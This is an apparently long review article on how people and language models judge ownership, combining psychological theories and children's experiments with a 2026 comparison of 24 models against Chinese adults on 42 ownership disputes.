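In an office with 20 people and 100 objects, there are 2,000 person-object pairs, and estimating how hard each person would compete for each object would take far too much computation. People presumably use shortcuts, such as looking at whose desk a mug is on. But the more the model relies on such shortcuts, the less its two systems contribute to explaining ownership judgments.

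Nancekivell and Pesowski (2023), in *Ownership as an extension of self*, prefer to base ownership on the idea that people's belongings are part of an extended self. Children do think people need permission to touch someone else's foot or pencil. Smith-Flores and colleagues reply that if belongings were like bodies, all interference with them should be unacceptable, but children accept unrequested repairs. People also accept some unrequested help with their bodies, such as a stranger brushing a wasp off their neck, so this objection isn't decisive.

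None of these accounts directly explains why Zhang and colleagues' participants split. In another commentary, Echelbarger and Tully (2023) argue that Boyer's framework makes such disagreements important to study. The framework might explain the split if people who focus on competition give more weight to who has the object, while people who focus on cooperation give more weight to what the parties intended. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a test would need a measure of each person's focus that does not depend on their ownership judgements.

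### Reading other people's intentions

A gift, a loan and a theft can all involve the same movement of an object from one person to another. Blazsek and Heintz therefore propose that people often judge ownership by mind-reading, which means inferring what others intend, believe and know. In their view, there is no need for a separate mental domain of ownership.

The newspaper experiment supports Blazsek and Heintz's theory, but their other two experiments are less encouraging. In one story from the second experiment, Joel announces online that he wants to get rid of his books, and Sean takes one after either seeing the announcement or missing it. Across three such stories with 310 adults, 31% thought it was wrong to take the item without knowing about the permission, against 11% when the taker did know. Blazsek and Heintz had also predicted a clear difference in who was named as the new owner,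 but 60% named the taker when the taker didn't know and 67% when the taker did, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weaker evidence against their theory than it seems, because Joel wants to get rid of the books in both versions, and an owner's intentions may matter more than a taker's knowledge.

The third experiment, with 629 adults, used arbitrary customs. In one story, people in an invented country called Mebusia customarily let anyone in a green coat have the window seat. Hans, who knows the custom in some versions but not in others, takes that seat as a man in a green coat approaches. Blazsek and Heintz expected participants to be least willing to call the taker the owner when he knowingly broke the custom. But across the stories, 80% called him the owner in that case, the highest figure in the experiment, compared with 45% when he broke it unknowingly.

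They attribute the 80% figure to noise. The difference between it and the 71% for takers who knowingly followed the custom could be chance, but the gap between 80% and 45% is far too large for that. They also suggest that some participants took "own" to mean "have", which is plausible for a train seat. But Hans has the seat whether or not he knows the custom, so this reading does not explain why his ignorance made such a difference. His knowledge evidently mattered, but not in the way the theory predicted.

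*Social Validation Influences Individuals’ Judgments about Ownership* provides better support. It reports that a person's claim to an item is weaker if they already knew about its earlier ownership. Witnesses who validated a claim protected it against a rival, but merely telling other people about it did not. Both findings fit the idea that ownership depends partly on what people know and accept about each other's claims.

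If mind-reading is central, children who are better at it should also be better at judging ownership. McDermott and Noles tested this in *The role of age, theory of mind, and linguistic ability* (2018), with 54 children aged four to six. The children watched 16 short animations in which characters passed a toy between them, gave it as a present, stole it or controlled permission to use it. They also took tests of language and of understanding other people's emotions, desires and false beliefs. Older children judged ownership more like adults did (a correlation of 0.33), but neither mind-reading nor language scores significantly improved the prediction of these judgements.

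Rochat and colleagues had found the same with a simpler task. A child helped to move a hidden ball while an adult was out of the room, then predicted where the adult would look for it. A quarter of the three-year-olds and almost three quarters of the five-year-olds correctly said she would look in the original place. Within each age group, passing this test was not significantly associated with any of the ownership judgements.

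These results count against the strong claim that ownership understanding simply develops out of mind-reading, but they are a weak test of Blazsek and Heintz's narrower proposal. With 54 children, a correlation below about 0.27 would not have been significant. Five-year-olds clearly outperformed four-year-olds only on the animations in which characters had the toy in turn, which require little insight into anyone's intentions. They did no better than four-year-olds on the gift animations, where the giver's intention matters most. None of Rochat and colleagues' doll stories depended on an owner's intention. A stronger test would relate children's mind-reading scores to their answers about a toy forgotten on a bus and a toy left by a bin.

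### A learner that has only text

Psychologists developed these theories to explain people, so we can only infer what they imply for a language model. The model is trained on a lot of text about toys, bodies and rivals, but it doesn't have any of these itself.

If knowledge of ownership is a naive theory, text is probably a good place to learn it, because stories often connect owning something with being allowed to use it, being asked for it and being upset at losing it. A model that had learned these connections as a whole should revise them together. After reading that Sally gave Billy the ball, it should change its answers about whose ball it is, who can lend it and who would mind losing it. If it changed only its answer about whose ball it is, it would have learned separate associations. However, if children start with some of the theory, a model may need far more examples than they do.

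Boyer's account suggests a different weakness. A model could learn people's verdicts about ownership from text without anything like the competitive and cooperative systems that produce them in people. It might then do well on familiar disputes and badly on new kinds of resource, such as a reserved slot on a shared computer. Text also often describes rivalry and cooperation, so a model might still learn enough about both to work out new cases. But a person who pushes into a queue risks starting a quarrel and losing other people's goodwill. A model can identify whose turn it is without having any such reason to wait, unless its training supplies one.

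If the extended-self account is right, a language model's knowledge of ownership would be second-hand, because the model has no body from which to extend the idea. Its answers could still be right, since judging that a pencil is Sally's requires knowing how Sally and other people regard the pencil, and people write about that at length.

On the mind-reading account, a model's judgments about ownership depend heavily on how clearly the text reveals people's intentions. A narrator can state that a passenger meant to come back for his newspaper. An agent that finds a folder nobody has opened for a year usually has to infer from dates, names and old messages whether the owner has abandoned it or still wants it. A model could therefore judge written disputes well and still make mistakes about files.

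## A test of 24 language models against human judgements

Xiao and colleagues' September 2026 study uses the Competing Ownership Attribution Task (COAT), a set of 42 short disputes in which respondents divide 100 points among the claimants. In a rough paraphrase of one dispute, A asks B to plough A's field, and B finds a clay jar full of old coins and picks it up. A did not know the jar was there, is away when B finds it, and hears nothing about it afterwards. Respondents judge how much the coins belong to A and how much to B.

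Someone who thinks landowners own whatever lies in their soil might give A all 100 points, while someone who puts more weight on B's discovery might give A 30 and B 70. Xiao and colleagues deliberately wrote disputes in which each claimant has a case, so COAT can't show whether a model would correctly judge the stories about the birthday present and the stolen bus, which have right answers.

### The disputes and the respondents

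The disputes fall into five categories: acquiring things, transferring them, possessing or caring for them over a long time, contributing to their creation, and dividing the property of a group. In one dispute, a walnut drops from A's tree onto B's land. In another, an employee registers a social media account under their own name to promote the company's products, runs it for years at the company's expense, and then leaves the company. Thirty disputes have two claimants, eleven have three, and one has four.

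In some disputes, one person makes something out of another person's material. The object is a grass rabbit in one version, an iron sword in another and a gold necklace in a third. These versions differ both in the price of the material and in the kind of work, such as weaving grass or forging iron. If respondents treat the makers differently, price is therefore only one possible reason.

Xiao and colleagues recruited 109 adults in China through online platforms and excluded one who failed an attention check. After two practice questions, each participant judged all 42 disputes in random order, dragging sliders to divide the points. A reminder explained that "belonging" meant owning the thing, not just holding, using or looking after it. This should have prevented the confusion between "own" and "have" that may have affected Blazsek and Heintz's story about the train seat.

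The test covered 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as how much it reasons before answering. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, to models from the summer of 2026, and included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and several Chinese models. Each configuration received the disputes in Chinese, as the human participants had, and answered every dispute five times. Each answer came from a new conversation, so a model could not see its earlier answers. This produced 5,040 answers from models, compared with 4,536 from people.

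People and models worked under slightly different conditions. The study took people about 20 minutes, less than half a minute per dispute, and their instructions asked for an intuitive judgement. The models' prompt told them to read carefully and complete any necessary thinking before answering, and many ran with a high reasoning setting. Some of the differences between people and models could therefore be due to people answering quickly and models deliberating. Giving a second group of people the models' instructions and more time would show how much this matters.

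### Measuring how far apart two answers are

Xiao and colleagues compared answers using total variation distance, the share of the points that would have to move to turn one answer into the other. If you give A 90 points and B 10, and a friend gives A 70 and B 30, moving 20 of the 100 points makes the answers match, so the distance is 0.2. Similarity is one minus the distance, or 0.8 here. To compare two respondents, they averaged the similarity over all 42 disputes.

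They also measured how evenly each answer divided the points, using normalised entropy:

*E* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

Here *k* is the number of claimants and each *p* is one claimant's share of the points. A claimant with no points adds nothing to the sum. An answer of 100/0 scores 0, 90/10 scores about 0.47, 70/30 about 0.88, and 50/50 scores 1. Dividing by log *k* makes an even split score 1 for any number of claimants.

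Finally, they sorted the disputes by how the answers were distributed. In some, the answers clustered around a single judgement. In others, they formed distinct groups, as when some people give everything to A and others give everything to B. In the rest, the answers were too scattered to fit either description.

| | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity between two respondents of this kind | 0.700 | 0.829 |
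| Average evenness of an answer | 0.506 | 0.788 |
| Disputes with one shared judgement | 18 | 28 |
| Disputes with distinct groups of opinion | 14 | 5 |
| Disputes with scattered answers | 10 | 9 |

The average similarity between a model and a person was 0.698, almost exactly the same as between two people. This means about 30 points have to move to match a model's answer to a person's, or one person's answer to another's, compared with only about 17 between two models.

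The models also divided the points much more evenly than people did, with an average evenness of 0.788 compared with 0.506. In a dispute with two claimants, 0.788 corresponds to a split of about 76/24, and 0.506 to about 89/11. These splits are only illustrations, since an average of 0.506 could also come from half the answers being 100/0 and half being 50/50.

### Why equal similarity is not a match

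A similarity score, like an average, can hide a split in opinion, so the closeness of 0.698 and 0.700 doesn't show that a model's answers could pass for a participant's. Suppose half of a large group gives the jar of coins entirely to A and the other half gives it entirely to B. Two people picked at random agree completely half the time and disagree completely the other half, so their average similarity is 0.5. A model that always answers 50/50 also has a similarity of 0.5 to each person.

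The standard of 0.7 is also not demanding. In the disputes with two claimants, a respondent who always gave the median human answer would, on average, be at least as close to people as a randomly chosen participant is, and usually closer, because the median has the smallest average distance to all the other answers. The models were no closer than a random participant. They agreed with each other far more than people did, so they had evidently settled on similar answers, but these were often not in the middle of human opinion.

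Xiao and colleagues used energy distance to compare whole sets of answers. For each dispute, they doubled the average distance between a model's five answers and the 108 human answers, then subtracted the average distance among the model's own answers and the average distance among the people's. The result is zero if the model's answers are distributed in the same way as people's, and Rizzo and Székely (2016) note in *Energy distance* that it is zero only then. The distances are straight-line distances between answers, with the points divided by 100, so they are not on the same scale as total variation distance. Compared with the divided group, the model that always answers 50/50 would score about 0.71, so this measure detects the mismatch that average similarity misses.

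A perfect imitator of the participants would not score zero with only five answers per dispute, because five answers can't reproduce the spread of 108. The similarity figures imply that five participants picked at random would score roughly 0.09. The 24 models averaged 0.336. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came closest to the human answers at 0.187, about twice the score expected from five participants. Google's Gemma 3 12B was furthest at 0.522, followed by OLMo 2 13B at 0.505.

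### Whether newer models come closer

Newer models came closer to human judgements, mainly because the oldest ones were so far off. The seven earliest models averaged 0.40 and the other seventeen 0.31. Among those seventeen, the eight older models averaged 0.32 and the nine newer ones 0.30, and most of that difference was due to Qwen 3.8 Max. The second-closest model overall, at 0.265, was one of the oldest, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 built on an earlier Qwen model. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more recent and capable model, scored 0.374.

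Size could explain much of the early improvement, since Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B are both small. A larger comparison also suggests that size matters. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models the materials of 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning and correlated the models' average answers with people's. Larger models matched people better. Among models with published weights, release date made no significant difference to the match on text experiments after controlling for size. The best model's squared correlation with people on text was 0.59, while the estimated reliability of the human averages was 0.93. If ownership is like the other topics in that collection, a newer model won't necessarily close the gap.

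The three closest models on COAT all come from the Qwen family or build on it. The participants were Chinese, which probably helped the Chinese models, but only slightly. Leaving out the seven earliest models, the Chinese ones average 0.30 and the others 0.32. Without Qwen 3.8 Max the difference nearly disappears, so that model's closeness doesn't seem to come from something Chinese models share.

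The participants' nationality matters more for interpreting the scores, since a model with a poor score might match Brazilian or Kenyan adults better than it matches Chinese ones. The scores also don't show whether any model judges as children do, because no children took the test. A model that answered like the seven-year-olds who let a giver keep her gift could get any score.

### How alike the models are

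The variance among the models' answers was 32.6% of the variance among people's. Variance is a squared quantity, so measured in points, the models' answers were spread a bit more than half as widely. The models also differed from one another in fewer ways. In a principal component analysis, which breaks the differences among respondents into independent patterns, 14 patterns accounted for 80% of the variance among models, compared with 18 among people.

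The main similarity figures use each model's average over its five answers, which removes random variation and could make the models look more alike. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the individual answers. Models were still more similar to one another than people were, even when comparisons of a model with itself were left out. But for 23 of the 24 models, the answers differed more from other models' answers than from one another, by a factor of about 1.8 on average. Someone who wants a second opinion on an inheritance dispute will therefore get more variety by asking another model than by asking the same one again, though still less than by asking another person.

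Researchers have found similar clustering on other subjects. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of ethical judgements, found that pairs of leading models gave the same label 91% of the time, compared with 88% for pairs of human annotators. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with other models' ratings but only at 0.47 with people's.

The closest parallel to COAT may be a study of legal reasonableness, another matter on which there is seldom a correct answer. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people for reasonable quantities in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers were mostly within the human range, but usually much closer together. For the landlord, nearly all of them were 24 hours, as if the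 law set a fixed rule. One exception was how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, where the models' answers varied more than people's did.

Showing that models' answers are unusually alike requires a human comparison group, and the best-known claim of this kind lacks one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which Xiao and colleagues see themselves as extending, reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed this example and found one dominant metaphor, the river, and many rarer ones. It also pointed out that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the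 similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence.

COAT avoids both problems. People and models judged the same disputes, and their divisions of points can be compared directly, without software that estimates whether two texts mean the same thing. COAT is therefore better evidence of homogeneity than the metaphors were, though on a much narrower subject.

It is less clear why the models are so alike. Patel and colleagues list several likely causes: developers use overlapping web text, train the models to predict the next token, choose similar architectures, and refine the models in similar ways. COAT cannot separate the effects of these causes. The models also ran with different sampling settings and through different services, so the differences between them may not come from training. Running COAT on the same models before and after post-training would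 at least show whether the even splits come from the original training text or from developers rewarding answers that sound fair to both sides.

### Where people split into camps

People formed distinct groups of opinion in 14 of the 42 disputes and models did in five, with no dispute in common. This doesn't show that models avoid the questions that divide people, because a small overlap would be expected anyway. Five disputes drawn at random from the 42 would have about a 12% chance of including none of the 14 that divided people.

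In the 14 disputes that split people into camps, the models reached a single shared judgement 11 times and gave scattered answers three times. That is a slightly higher rate of agreement than in the other 28 disputes, where they shared a judgement 17 times, so the models were no less likely to agree when people were split. In a dispute over a reassigned phone number, for instance, people's answers clustered around 0, 50 and 100 points for the number's first user, while the models' answers clustered around 25.

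The counts of 28 and 18 measure only agreement within each group. Models can unanimously favour one claimant while people unanimously favour another, as happened in at least one dispute.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found a related pattern in moral judgements. They took 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum, where commenters had judged whether somebody's behaviour was acceptable, and asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as the commenters had given. The models matched people well on dilemmas where people agreed, but the match worsened as disagreement increased. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. Pooling the verdicts of several models reduced the difference only to about 30 points, as one would expect if the models tend to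 make the same choice.

### What a compromise leaves out

A model's answer of 50/50 could mean that A and B each own half of the thing, that one of them owns all of it and the model can't tell which, or that half of all people would side with each, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model has represented both camps. If A and B each own half of a piano, for example, neither should sell it without the other, whereas if it is unclear which of them owns it, one may turn out to have no say. COAT asked how far the thing belonged to each party, which fits part-ownership best, but the two numbers alone don't show how a model arrived at them.

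The difference matters to people seeking advice. Suppose a couple are separating and ask a chatbot who should keep the piano. They would not learn from an answer of 60/40 that most people give it entirely to one partner and a substantial minority give it entirely to the other. Zhang and colleagues found that people are overconfident about consensus, so the couple may not suspect that opinion is split. If every chatbot they try gives roughly the same compromise, they are likely to take it for the general view.

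Asking one model the same question many times does not reproduce the camps found among people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) explains that repeated answers from one model vary randomly around a single judgement, whereas answers from different people vary because their judgements differ. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, hardly changed the answers in that study. When Wu and colleagues sampled several models repeatedly, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, and Claude Opus 10%.

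Asking a model to predict how people would answer works much better than sampling its own answers. Wu and colleagues scored how far a set of answers departs from the human one, from 0 to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, the median score was 0.29 when they sampled its own answers ten times, and 0.11 when they asked it to estimate the distribution of human responses. So the model could estimate fairly well how people disagree, even though its own answers did not reflect this. Xiao and colleagues suggest trying the same with ownership disputes. If it worked, a chatbot could tell the couple that people are divided about the piano, and roughly how, instead of offering them a split that few people would endorse.

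An agent can't always compromise. If a departing employee and the company both claim a social media account, an agent told to delete it either deletes it or doesn't. A model that gives the employee 40 points might therefore ask the employee first, or it might delete the account because the company has the larger share. In Russo and colleagues' dilemmas, where the models had to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time on questions that divided people about evenly. Xiao and colleagues collected only divisions of points, so their results don't show whether an agent would ask first or delete the account.

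## Model and human judgements compared cue by cue

Finding out which grounds for ownership people and models weigh differently requires looking at individual disputes, because COAT's overall scores do not show this. For some disputes, Xiao and colleagues give a typical answer, the one with the smallest total distance to the other answers in its group. When respondents split into two groups, each group has its own typical answer.

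| Dispute | Points for | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amber that a wave carried off | The later finder | 100 | 40 or 70 |
| Rabbit woven from another person's grass | The maker | 90 | 80 |
| Sword forged from another person's iron | The maker | 14 or 70 | 70 |
| Piano donated for a class that never ran | The donor | 85 | 15 or 60 |
| Cottage that somebody else lived in for years | The first owner | 89 | 45 |
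| Tent that a couple shared | The original buyer | 51 or 100 | 70 |
| Lost dog that a finder cared for | The first owner | Scattered | 40 or 65 |

The human figures all come from adults in China, whereas most of the experiments on children took place elsewhere and made each child choose between two characters. Comparing these results can show whether a cue shifts judgements in the same direction, but not whether a model relies on it as much as a child does. A forced choice can also hide a wish to share. In *Who Is the Rightful Owner?*, even adults sometimes first answered that both characters could own or play with the toy, and the experimenters then made them pick one.

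### Finding a thing and taking it

In the amber dispute, A searches a public beach and digs a piece of amber out of the wet sand, but a wave carries it off before A can pick it up. B, who knows nothing about this, finds it nearby and takes it. People typically gave B all 100 points. The models formed two groups, one of which gave most of the points to A.

The human answer agrees with the court in *Pierson v. Post*, which ruled for the man who caught the fox. It fits less well with Friedman's proposal that people ask who was necessary for anyone to possess the thing. B might never have found the amber if A had not dug it up, but the typical participant gave A nothing. Perhaps people assumed the sea would have uncovered it anyway.

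Children's answers to similar questions are mixed. When one doll saw a toy first and another grabbed it first, the children in Rochat and colleagues' seven settings chose between them at chance. Dani children favoured the person who achieved a goal over the person who had started pursuing it. The models' intermediate answers resemble the first result only superficially, because children can choose at chance as a group even if each child firmly favours one doll or the other.

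### Grass, iron and gold

The models may have counted A's digging in A's favour, since they also weighted work heavily in the disputes about making things. In the rabbit dispute, A gives B a bundle of wild grass to make whatever B chooses. B spends a long time weaving it, without pay, and they never discuss who will keep the result. People and models both strongly favoured B.

People disagreed about the iron sword. One group gave the maker 14 points, and a larger group gave 70. The models all gave 70 as well.

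The maker's average share was 43 points lower for the gold necklace than for the grass rabbit among people, and 21 points lower among models. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two drops is about 16 to 29 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both drops are in the same direction as the effect in *Not by labor alone*, where participants were less willing to give an artwork to the artist when the material was expensive.

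Models divide points more evenly in general, but this probably explains only part of why their answers change less. If the averages for the rabbit were close to the typical answers of 90 and 80, people gave the maker of the necklace about 47 points and models gave about 59. A model that differed from people only in dividing points more evenly would have given between 47 and 50. The calculation is rough, because a typical answer is not an average, but it supports Xiao and colleagues' suggestion that models put a steadier emphasis on creative work.

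In *The Effect of Creative Labor on Property-Ownership Transfer*, preschoolers also favoured the maker of a clay model more than adults did. This is weak evidence that the language models are childlike, because the clay experiment did not vary the price of the material, and the language models' answers did change with the material, though less than people's did.

It is also unclear whether the rabbit dispute is about labour. A hands over the grass for B to use as B likes, so a reader could reasonably take it as a gift, which would mean B owned the grass before weaving it. Readers would be less likely to assume that gold was a gift. The material's price may therefore affect what readers think A intended, as well as how they weigh the material against the work. To separate these effects, the story could state that A was giving the material away, or that A expected it back.

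### A gift that lost its purpose

A gift can depend on a purpose even if nobody says what should happen when the purpose fails. In one dispute, somebody donates a piano for a music class, which is then cancelled. People typically gave the donor 85 points. The models formed two groups, one giving the donor 60 points and the other 15.

A child with the first possessor bias would also say that the piano was the donor's, but would say the same about an ordinary gift. The adults presumably thought that this gift depended on the class. *Exploring the first possessor bias in children* found that at most 15% of American adults said a giver still owned something they had handed over and then wanted back, and that a fairer reason for wanting it back made no significant difference. The cancelled class therefore probably explains the donor's 85 points, although the two groups of adults also came from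 different countries. The models that gave the donor 15 points answered much as adults would about an ordinary gift.

COAT also includes sales to which the owner never agreed. In one, A lends B a music box that A received from a relative many years earlier. B claims to own it and sells it at a normal price to C, who inspects it and finds nothing unusual. B then can't be reached, and A finds that C has the music box. In the unauthorised sale whose answers Xiao and colleagues describe, neither the people nor the models agreed among themselves on a clear judgement. But people's answers extended further towards giving the original owner everything, while the models' answers clustered at lower values for that owner.

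The theft stories that children heard have no innocent buyer, so returning the stolen bus to Billy deprives only the thief. Returning the music box to A, however, deprives C, who paid for it in good faith. Legal systems also differ over whether A or C should bear the loss, so it isn't surprising that people's answers varied.

### The cottage and the neighbours

People and models disagree most sharply about a remote cottage. A inherits it and keeps the documents. B believes it has been abandoned, moves in, and lives there for many years, repairing it and paying for its upkeep. The neighbours gradually come to regard B as the owner. People agreed among themselves that the cottage was still mostly A's, with a typical answer of 89 points. The models also agreed among themselves, but gave A only 45.

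The nearest comparison with children is an item in Noles and Keil's experiments in which time passes but nothing changes hands. In that item, 95% of seven- and eight-year-olds and all older participants said the first possessor was still the owner. When the two parties were the experimenter and the participant, everyone in all three age groups gave that answer. So school-age children and adults do not seem to think that time alone weakens an owner's claim, at least for small objects.

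Besides waiting, B repaired the cottage, paid for it, honestly believed that nobody wanted it, and gained the neighbours' acceptance. Any of these could have shifted the models' answers towards B. Xiao and colleagues examined the effect of acceptance by comparing disputes in which other people did or did not recognise the later holder as the owner. With recognition, the later holder's average share was 16 points higher among models and about 4 points lower among people. Hedging cannot explain this difference, because it would make a change smaller without reversing its direction. But the disputes also differed in other ways, so recognition may not be the only cause.

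Five-year-olds who are told that a ball is Sally's mostly accept this, even while Billy is playing with it. But the children in that experiment don't otherwise know whose ball it is, so the statement is useful evidence. In the cottage story, the reader already knows that A inherited the cottage, and the neighbours' opinion gives no further information about the past.

The models may have answered this way because they treat the neighbours' belief as evidence, even though the story has already given the relevant facts. Or they may treat recognition as a way for B to become the owner, much as long, open occupation of land can lead to ownership in many legal systems. Although the prompt included a statement that this was not a test of legal knowledge, the models could still have picked up the idea from legal texts and ordinary discussions of squatters.

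The models also gave weight to later use when the original user had done nothing wrong. In the dispute over a mistakenly reassigned phone number, they typically gave 60 points to the person who had come to rely on it. For the couple's tent, one group of people divided ownership almost equally and another gave everything to the original buyer, while the models gave the buyer 70 points. The models' answer is a plausible compromise, but it is not close to either group's answer.

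### A lost dog and a companion robot

Caring for a dog takes more work than keeping an umbrella, so we might expect a longer period of care to give a stronger claim. COAT includes disputes in which a finder keeps a lost object or looks after a lost dog for years before the original owner reappears. People gave the dog's finder a much larger share than they gave the finders of ordinary objects. The difference was much smaller for the models, which gave the finders of objects more than people did and the dog's finder less.

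The models did distinguish between animals and objects in another set of disputes, in which a couple separated after living together for years. One partner had owned a dog or an object from the start, and the other had become the dog's main carer or shared the use of the object. Models and people both assigned the other partner more ownership of the dog than of the object, and the difference was similar in size. The models therefore seem to count care for an animal in a shared household, but count it less when the carer is a stranger who found the animal.

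The child experiments on animals tested which animals children regard as owned, not whether years of care can give an animal a new owner. Stories about lost toys come closer to that second question. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* describes an older study in which young children often let the finder keep a lost toy because the finder had found it, and support for returning it increased with age. But toys don't need care, so it is unclear what those children would say about a lost dog.

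Models and people also differed on the companion robot, whose carer received a larger share from models. When a plant replaced the robot, the carer's average share rose by 11 points among people and fell by 4 among models. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models may treat the robot as more like a living thing than the plant, while people do the opposite. This is possible, but owning a robot also involves different kinds of care and expense from owning a plant, and nobody has varied these separately.

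Children may not regard robots as ordinary objects either. Starmans and Friedman cite evidence that young children think robots can own things but inanimate objects cannot. Their account of living things emphasises autonomy, the ability to make one's own decisions. In their earlier work, adults' judgements about whether a man was owned depended on his autonomy, but not on his intelligence, emotions or use of language. If a respondent thought a companion robot was too autonomous to be owned, COAT could not record this view, because the claimants' points must add up to 100. COAT's dispute about a child has the same problem.

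### Which types of dispute differ most

Energy distance, which compares the models' whole set of answers with people's, varies considerably between COAT's five categories. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Category | Average energy distance |
| --- | --- |
| Transfer | 0.509 |
| Acquisition | 0.465 |
| Possession and care | 0.324 |
| Collective ownership | 0.239 |
| Origins and contributions | 0.233 |

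All 24 configurations were further from people on transfer and on acquisition than on origins and contributions, so the difference between the top and bottom of the table does not come from a few weak models. The origins category includes the rabbit, the sword and the necklace, so models' judgements can be relatively close to people's there and still change less than people's when the material changes.

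The transfer category contains only disputes over unauthorised sales to innocent buyers and gifts whose purpose has failed. The acquisition category contains only disputes over things that slip away before anyone takes hold of them and discoveries on somebody else's property. Neither includes the plain cases that children learn first, so the results don't show that models fail to understand gifts and thefts.

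The scores also depend on how much people agree. Suppose a model always divides the points 70/30. If every person gives the first claimant all 100 points, the energy distance is about 0.85. If people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the same model scores about 0.35. A high score for a category can therefore mean that people consistently gave nearly all the points to one claimant while the models split them more evenly, rather than that the models reasoned worse about that kind of dispute.

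### Do models favour whoever has the thing?

The cottage results suggest that models favour the current holder more than people do. The piano and lost-object results fit this pattern, since both groups of models gave the piano's recipient more than people did, and models also gave the finders of lost objects more.

The amber case contradicts the summary that models favour whoever holds the object. B has the amber at the end, and people gave B all of it, while the models gave B much less. The lost dog also counts against the summary, because the finder had looked after it for years and still received a smaller share from models than from people. A preference for the holder should have increased the share in both cases.

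Hedging explains more of the results. In the four disputes where people's typical answer strongly favoured one side (the amber, the rabbit, the piano and the cottage), the models always gave the other side more than people did. This other side was the holder in the cottage dispute but not in the amber dispute. Hedging alone would not have given the cottage's occupant more than half or left the piano's donor with 15 points. In those two disputes, the models probably also gave extra weight to what happened after the original owner gave up possession.

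Even this explanation is tentative, because Xiao and colleagues chose these disputes to illustrate different patterns, and they may not represent all 42. The best check would change only who holds the object at the end. For instance, the donated piano could be in the classroom in one version and still in the donor's house in another. If models favour the holder, their answers should change more than people's.

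Young children's best-known mistake, the first possessor bias, is the opposite of the models' mistake. In Blake and Harris's experiment with child characters, none of the two-year-olds and only 15% of the five-year-olds consistently favoured the current possessor. A child with this bias would give the cottage to A and the piano to its donor, whereas the models were less willing than adults to do either.

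That child would also agree with the adults about the amber, because A never took hold of it and B possessed it first. The child would get the rabbit wrong, because A had the grass first. Much of COAT therefore can't distinguish a mature judgement from a young child's simple rule, and a model could come closer to adults on several disputes by always naming the first possessor. Noles and Keil point out that the bias can be useful, because a child who needs strong evidence of a transfer is less likely to mistake a borrower for an owner or steal something by accident.

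### An early comparison with children

Before COAT, comparisons between language models and children mostly concerned other abilities. In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) adapted 12 classic experiments from developmental psychology for LaMDA, an early Google language model. They ran each task ten times, and human raters scored the responses from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that every answer was correct and as good as a child's.

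LaMDA did best on social and moral understanding, with an average of 4.33, compared with 2.91 on perception, 2.86 on understanding other minds and 1.34 on causal reasoning. Kosoy and colleagues suggested that a model can learn much about social and moral matters from language alone, but that causal reasoning may require exploring the physical world.

None of the 12 experiments tested ownership. In one, a character called Sally moves Anne's toy, but the questions concern only where the toy is and where Anne thinks it is. The two social and moral experiments tested whether LaMDA preferred a helpful character to an obstructive one, and whether it offered help to somebody who had dropped something. LaMDA sometimes offered help even when the person had dropped the object on purpose. Whether the owner meant to let go of it also separates a discarded toy from a lost one, but offering to pick something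 up is not a judgement about who owns it, so LaMDA's mistake is little evidence of how it would have judged a discarded toy.

LaMDA is also several generations old, so its low scores don't show what current models can do. The study is now more useful for its methods. In a pilot, LaMDA cited published papers in its answers, which suggested that it recognised the experiments. Kosoy and colleagues therefore changed the names, objects and colours. They also replaced the word "blicket" with "zerpda". Psychologists had invented "blicket" so that children could not already know it, but it had since become common in the research literature.

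*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and other models outperformed seven- to ten-year-olds on simple stories about false beliefs, but many openly available models failed when researchers altered the task in trivial ways. A correct answer to a famous story is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about false beliefs, unless it also answers correctly when the details change.

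*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison with children, also did not include ownership. It compared models that process text and images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six tasks covering mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, visual patterns, mental rotation and reasoning about other people's beliefs and emotions. On mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people, larger models' patterns of answers were closer to those of more able children, while the smallest models' patterns were closer to those of less able and often younger children. A model can therefore resemble a child in its mistakes as well as in its number of correct answers, and it would be worth testing whether this holds for the first possessor bias.

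### Giving models the children's stories

No one appears to have published a study that gives current language models the ownership stories used with children. Such a study would be cheap to run, and most of the materials exist. Noles and Keil's stories cover the main kinds of transfer and loss, and asking Blake and Harris's three questions would let researchers compare the models' answers with preschoolers' answers.

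The stories should match closely. Suppose Ana has a "tervick". The object is invented, with no known price or typical owner, so that it doesn't suggest an answer the way a wrapped birthday present might. In different versions, Ana gives it to Ben, lends it to him, leaves it on a bench by mistake or puts it in a bin, or Ben takes it without asking. Ben ends up holding the tervick in every version, so a model that always names the holder, or always names the first possessor, will get some of them wrong.

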